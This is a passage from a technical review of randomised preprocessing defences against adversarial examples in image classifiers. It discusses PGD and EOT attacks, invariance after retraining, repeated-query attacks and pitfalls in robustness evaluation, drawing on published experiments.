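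The pruning row has a different problem, because its test almost certainly attacked a faulty copy of pruning. According to the appendix of *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, the test reused the 2018 study's code and settings and changed only the number of draws. The *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* had described the fault in that code two years earlier. Pruning does fail against BPDA, but this row doesn't show that ordinary PGD breaks a correct implementation.

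The remaining evidence comes from cropping and resizing, and from a separate test on 1,000 ImageNet images. In that test, the defence rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. With 50 gradients per image, PGD succeeded every time, whether it took ten steps with five draws each or 50 steps with one. The evidence that most random defences have too little randomness is therefore good for simple image transformations but limited for other designs.

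PGD can work without EOT because it uses a fresh random draw at every step, so a long run averages over many draws. Suppose an attack can change a pixel value by up to 8/255 in either direction, and 60% of draws give a gradient with the right sign for that pixel value. If each step is wider than the whole allowed range, only the last gradient determines the final value, and the average change in the harmful direction is (0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 8)/255 = 1.6/255. With steps of 1/255, the value drifts towards the harmful end of the range and mostly stays near it, so the average change is about 6/255.

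This explains why Gao and colleagues found that PGD worked best with small steps when it used one draw and with larger steps when it averaged several.

Averaging gradients over several noise draws (EOT) did help when the noise was heavy. Gao and colleagues attacked smoothed ImageNet networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained, aiming to force one particular wrong label within a perturbation budget of 8/255. With 1,000 gradients per image at σ = 0.5, the attack succeeded on 34.8% of images when it took 1,000 steps with one draw each, and on 40.3% when it took 100 steps with ten draws each. At σ = 0.25, PGD did well without averaging if it ran for more steps.

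These successes don't contradict the smoothing guarantee, because a change of 8/255 to every pixel value in an ImageNet image is far larger than any radius the defender can certify with this noise.

Gao and colleagues still recommend EOT for thorough tests, but only after the attacker has tuned the standard attack. If researchers break a defence using only EOT, readers may wrongly conclude that the defence is safe against simpler attacks.

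### The network has to ignore the noise

A defender could add more randomness, but an ordinary network then misclassifies many clean images. The defender therefore usually retrains the network on images that have gone through the defence. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining undoes the protection.

Write t(x) for the randomly changed image and F for the network. The network is invariant to the defence if

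F(t(x)) = F(x) for every image and every random draw

A network that is perfectly invariant to the randomness gives the same answers with the defence as without it. Any adversarial input that fools the plain network also fools the defended one, so the attacker can ignore the randomness. Real networks are only partly invariant, so the question is how much robustness they lose as they become more invariant.

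Gao and colleagues study this with a model in which each "image" is a single number x. There are two equally common classes, y = −1 and y = +1, and x follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1. The attacker can move x by up to ε. The defence goes through four stages:

1. **No defence.** The classifier answers with the sign of x. It is right with probability Φ(1), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attacker moves x towards zero, so the answer is still right after the attack with probability Φ(1 − ε).
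2. **Noise.** The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The mean isn't zero because image transformations often shift images as well as scatter them. The result has mean y + 1 and standard deviation s = √(1 + σ²). The classifier still divides the classes at zero, so it is right with probability ½[Φ(0) + Φ(2/s)] before the attack and ½[Φ(−ε/s) + Φ((2 − ε)/s)] after it.
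3. **Retraining.** The classifier moves its border to 1, halfway between the shifted classes. The two probabilities become Φ(1/s) and Φ((1 − ε)/s).
4. **Voting.** The defender takes the majority over many draws. The noise is now symmetric around the border, so the majority always matches the sign of x, and the defence is back at the first stage.

The table shows the results for ε = 0.5 and σ = 1.

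| Stage | Right before the attack | Right after it, out of all inputs | Right after it, out of inputs that were right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Retraining | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Voting | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where noise adds 3.5 points and the later stages remove that gain. Measured over all inputs, as is usual, noise lowers accuracy under attack by about eight points and the later stages restore it. The two results differ because noise makes the network misclassify many inputs before any attack, and the last column leaves those inputs out. A defence can therefore look more robust by this measure simply because it makes more mistakes on clean inputs.

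This measure of robustness also weakens the theorem that robustness strictly falls as invariance rises. The proof sets ε and σ to 1, which makes accuracy under attack exactly 50% of all inputs at every stage, wherever the classifier puts its border. Robustness, in the last column, is then 50% divided by clean accuracy, so it has to fall whenever clean accuracy rises. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that a more invariant classifier gets more attacked inputs wrong.

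A one-dimensional model also can't show how much randomness helps when different draws have different weak spots, as they may with real images. This is the main way randomness could help. In one dimension, the harmful direction is the same for every draw, so the attacker always knows which way to move x. This is like the earlier example of classifiers with parallel borders, where mixing can't help.

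### What retraining did to real networks

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Gao and colleagues started with a ResNet-34 that had 96.9% accuracy on Imagenette and applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to its inputs, including blurring, swirling and noise. They ran 200 steps of a PGD attack with an automatically adjusted step size, before and after retraining the network on transformed images. Retraining raised the defended network's clean accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. The network lost much of its robustness before its clean accuracy recovered, so a defender couldn't keep both by stopping the training early.

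They also tested Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, with 100 steps of targeted PGD, 20 draws per step and a budget of 8/255.

| σ | Clean accuracy before retraining | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before retraining | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

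Attacks succeeded more often after retraining in every row, as Gao and colleagues predicted. But at σ = 0.5 and above, the network before retraining was barely more accurate than random guessing among ten classes. Noise that strong probably obscured both the picture and the attacker's change to it, so the 0.0% attack success rate doesn't show a usable defence.

A defender would choose among the retrained networks, and the attack's success rate against these falls from 63.1% to 12.3% as the noise increases. This doesn't fit the claim that robustness disappears once the network copes with the noise. A network that gives the same label to many noisy copies of an image has to be fairly smooth around that image, and this smoothness protects it. Gao and colleagues' own pictures support this, since the adversarial changes they built against networks trained with more noise were visibly smoother.

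The remaining robustness then comes from what the network learned rather than from the attacker's uncertainty about the random draw. It also comes with a 27-point drop in clean accuracy between the first row and the last. The attacks were targeted, so some that missed their target label may still have produced a wrong one.

The loss of accuracy depends on the task. The code page for *stochastic preprocessing defenses* lists 92.36% accuracy for a network retrained with noise of σ = 0.5 on Imagenette, whose larger pictures tolerate more noise, compared with 96.31% for the ordinary network. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* reports a similar trade-off for noise that follows the network's own patterns of variation. Stronger attacks required stronger noise, which lowered clean accuracy.

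Gao and colleagues expected DiffPure to face the same problem, because its diffusion model removes the noise, which makes the whole system more invariant. They couldn't test this because attacking eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their graphics card. They warned that DiffPure's designers had probably attacked it with too few steps and random draws. Later attacks lowered its accuracy considerably.

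### Where noise still helps

In a 2022 blog post about their research, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao and colleagues report finding no evidence that random image transformations defend against white-box attackers. They make an exception for randomised smoothing, which uses noise to certify a decision.

They also accept that noise helps against attackers who can send only a few queries, because it disturbs the search for an adversarial input. Even then, an attacker may be able to work out which transformations the service uses and average over them on a private copy, unless the defender keeps changing them.

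One recommendation for new designs is to use randomness that splits a task into independent parts. For example, a speech system could process a random choice of frequency bands, or a defender could send each image to a random one of several networks that don't share weak spots. The attacker would then have to defeat every part with one change. A randomised ensemble works when its networks are independent in this way, but even BARRE's networks rarely were.

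### Repeated tries

An attacker who fails against a random defence can often submit the same input again, and doesn't need gradients or scores to do so. If the defence gives a wrong answer on 5% of draws, the probability of at least one wrong answer in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Lucas and colleagues call this the "nag factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

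Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomised smoothing. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, grouped the answers into votes of different sizes, and calculated how often a vote would be right many times in a row. They compared this with a version that used the same noise patterns for every prediction. The random version's accuracy fell as the attacker made more attempts, while the fixed version's stayed the same. This happened at every vote size, including the 100 copies that Cohen and colleagues had used. The paper describes no adversarial changes to these images, so the ordinary errors caused by noise were enough to lower the accuracy.

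Fixing the noise doesn't remove those errors. If every image has a 5% chance of a wrong answer, then with one fixed draw the model always misclassifies about 5% of images and always classifies the rest correctly. That is better on average against a persistent attacker, but an attacker who finds one of the misclassified images can keep using it. Fixing the noise also gives up the smoothing guarantee, which requires fresh draws.

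Taking a majority vote over fresh random draws makes an attacker less likely to succeed by resubmitting the same image. Suppose an altered image gets the right label on 60% of draws and one rival label on the rest. An answer based on a single draw is wrong 40% of the time, so 20 tries will almost always produce at least one wrong answer. A vote over 100 draws is wrong only about 1.7% of the time, but 20 tries still give the attacker a 29% chance of success. With 1,000 draws per vote, that chance is negligible.

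A vote over many random predictions gives the attacker a stable target. The attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT) to look for a change to the input that lowers the right label's share of the votes below a rival's. If the attacker finds one, the vote will be wrong nearly every time.

Researchers therefore disagree about what counts as a successful attack. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test must use the defence's average output, and that attackers should check an adversarial input on enough draws before claiming success. Lucas and colleagues count a single lucky draw as a success, because that is all a persistent attacker needs. The first test suits a system that averages many runs, while the second suits one that answers from a few runs and lets people retry. The choice of test can matter a great deal, as the re-tests of DiffPure showed.

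Potdevin and colleagues had earlier proposed measuring robustness across copies of a network installed on different devices, each with its own random seed. An adversarial input that works on one device might then fail on most others. They compare this to address space layout randomisation, which puts a program's data in different places in memory on each computer. If each device keeps its seed, an attacker gains nothing by repeating an input on one device, but can still try it on many devices.

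Repeated queries can also reveal information. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes a defence that alters the scores an online service returns. In its random version, each image has two possible reported losses, one high and one low. An attacker can repeat the query until both have appeared, then use the higher one to find an adversarial input, because it always rises and falls with the true loss. The paper uses the random version for its mathematical analysis but recommends a fixed rule in practice.

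### Whether fixed noise protects as well

Lucas and colleagues tested whether defences become less robust to white-box attacks when their noise is fixed. For smoothing, the fixed and random versions were about equally robust once each vote used five or more noisy copies. Fixed and random noise also gave nearly identical results for a defence that adds noise to an image and then moves it towards more typical images. They conclude that the robustness comes from averaging or cleaning the image, not from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise.

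Their results for DiffPure are harder to interpret. With one fixed noise pattern, its accuracy under attack was 67%. This rose to 83% when it alternated between two patterns, and was 88% in its original random form. Alternating between three patterns worked as well as full randomness. They take the 67% as a sign that most of the protection comes from the denoising.

The jump from one pattern to two suggests a weak attack. The share of wrong answers halved, from 33% to 17%, as it would if each adversarial input fooled only one of the two patterns. An attacker who knows both patterns could average over them exactly. The 88% is also well above the 70.64% that DiffPure's own designers measured at 8/255. The comparison may therefore reflect the attack's poor handling of changing noise more than any protection from the noise.

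### Misleading tests

Designers overestimated many of these defences because they tested them with attacks that the randomness had weakened. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of obfuscated gradients, and some designers also treated the absence of these signs as evidence of real robustness. Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers that did this, and offer Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample.

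Moderate noise can pass the checklist even when all the attacks are too weak, because most of the signs compare one attack with another and noise may weaken both. An iterative attack partly averages out the noise over its steps, so it still does better than a one-step attack. A large enough change overwhelms the noise, so an unlimited budget still gives 100% success. Lucas and colleagues point out that noise also disrupts the black-box attacks that would otherwise reveal a problem with the gradients.

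Adding EOT to the test isn't always enough either. Popovic and colleagues tried it with both one-step FGSM and PGD. On the DeiT-S transformer at 4/255, the noisy network had 41.56% accuracy under averaged FGSM, compared with 39.98% for the plain network under ordinary FGSM. Under averaged PGD, the noisy network was less accurate than the plain one. A designer who tested only with averaged FGSM would have concluded that the noise helped.

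Checklists also produce only yes-or-no results. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes several measures of how much a network hides its gradients, which take little compute and let researchers compare defences by degree. Such measures would suit defences like Parametric Noise Injection, where adversarial training provides real robustness and the noise adds an illusory gain.

Designers of recent defences test them more thoroughly but sometimes still rely on similar signs. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, the randomised network's accuracy at 8/255 falls from 79.80% after ten PGD steps to 76.10% after 100. The paper describes this steady decline as consistent with informative gradients. That is correct, but Parametric Noise Injection also behaved normally as attacks got stronger. If accuracy levels off after 100 steps, it may only mean that this particular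 attack has stopped making progress. A better attack may still succeed, as Sitawarin and colleagues' did against tuned random transformations.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested 13 defences and broke all of them. It calls randomised defences "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and concludes that adding randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for it.

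Lucas and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on gradients. The researcher tries a grid of points across a one- to six-dimensional slice of the space around an image, then runs PGD on the same slice. If the grid finds adversarial inputs that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading. On an undefended network, a single run of PGD succeeded on 92% of the images that any method could attack successfully, and the grid succeeded on 98%. On a network with k-Winners-Take-All, PGD succeeded on only 63%, while the grid succeeded on 95%. With 20 restarts, PGD still reached only 91%.

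The test examines only a six-dimensional slice of the 3,072-dimensional space around a CIFAR-10 image, so it can expose bad gradients but can't show that a network is robust. It also requires a network that always gives the same output for the same input. Partly for this reason, Lucas and colleagues ask designers of random defences to test a version with fixed noise as well.
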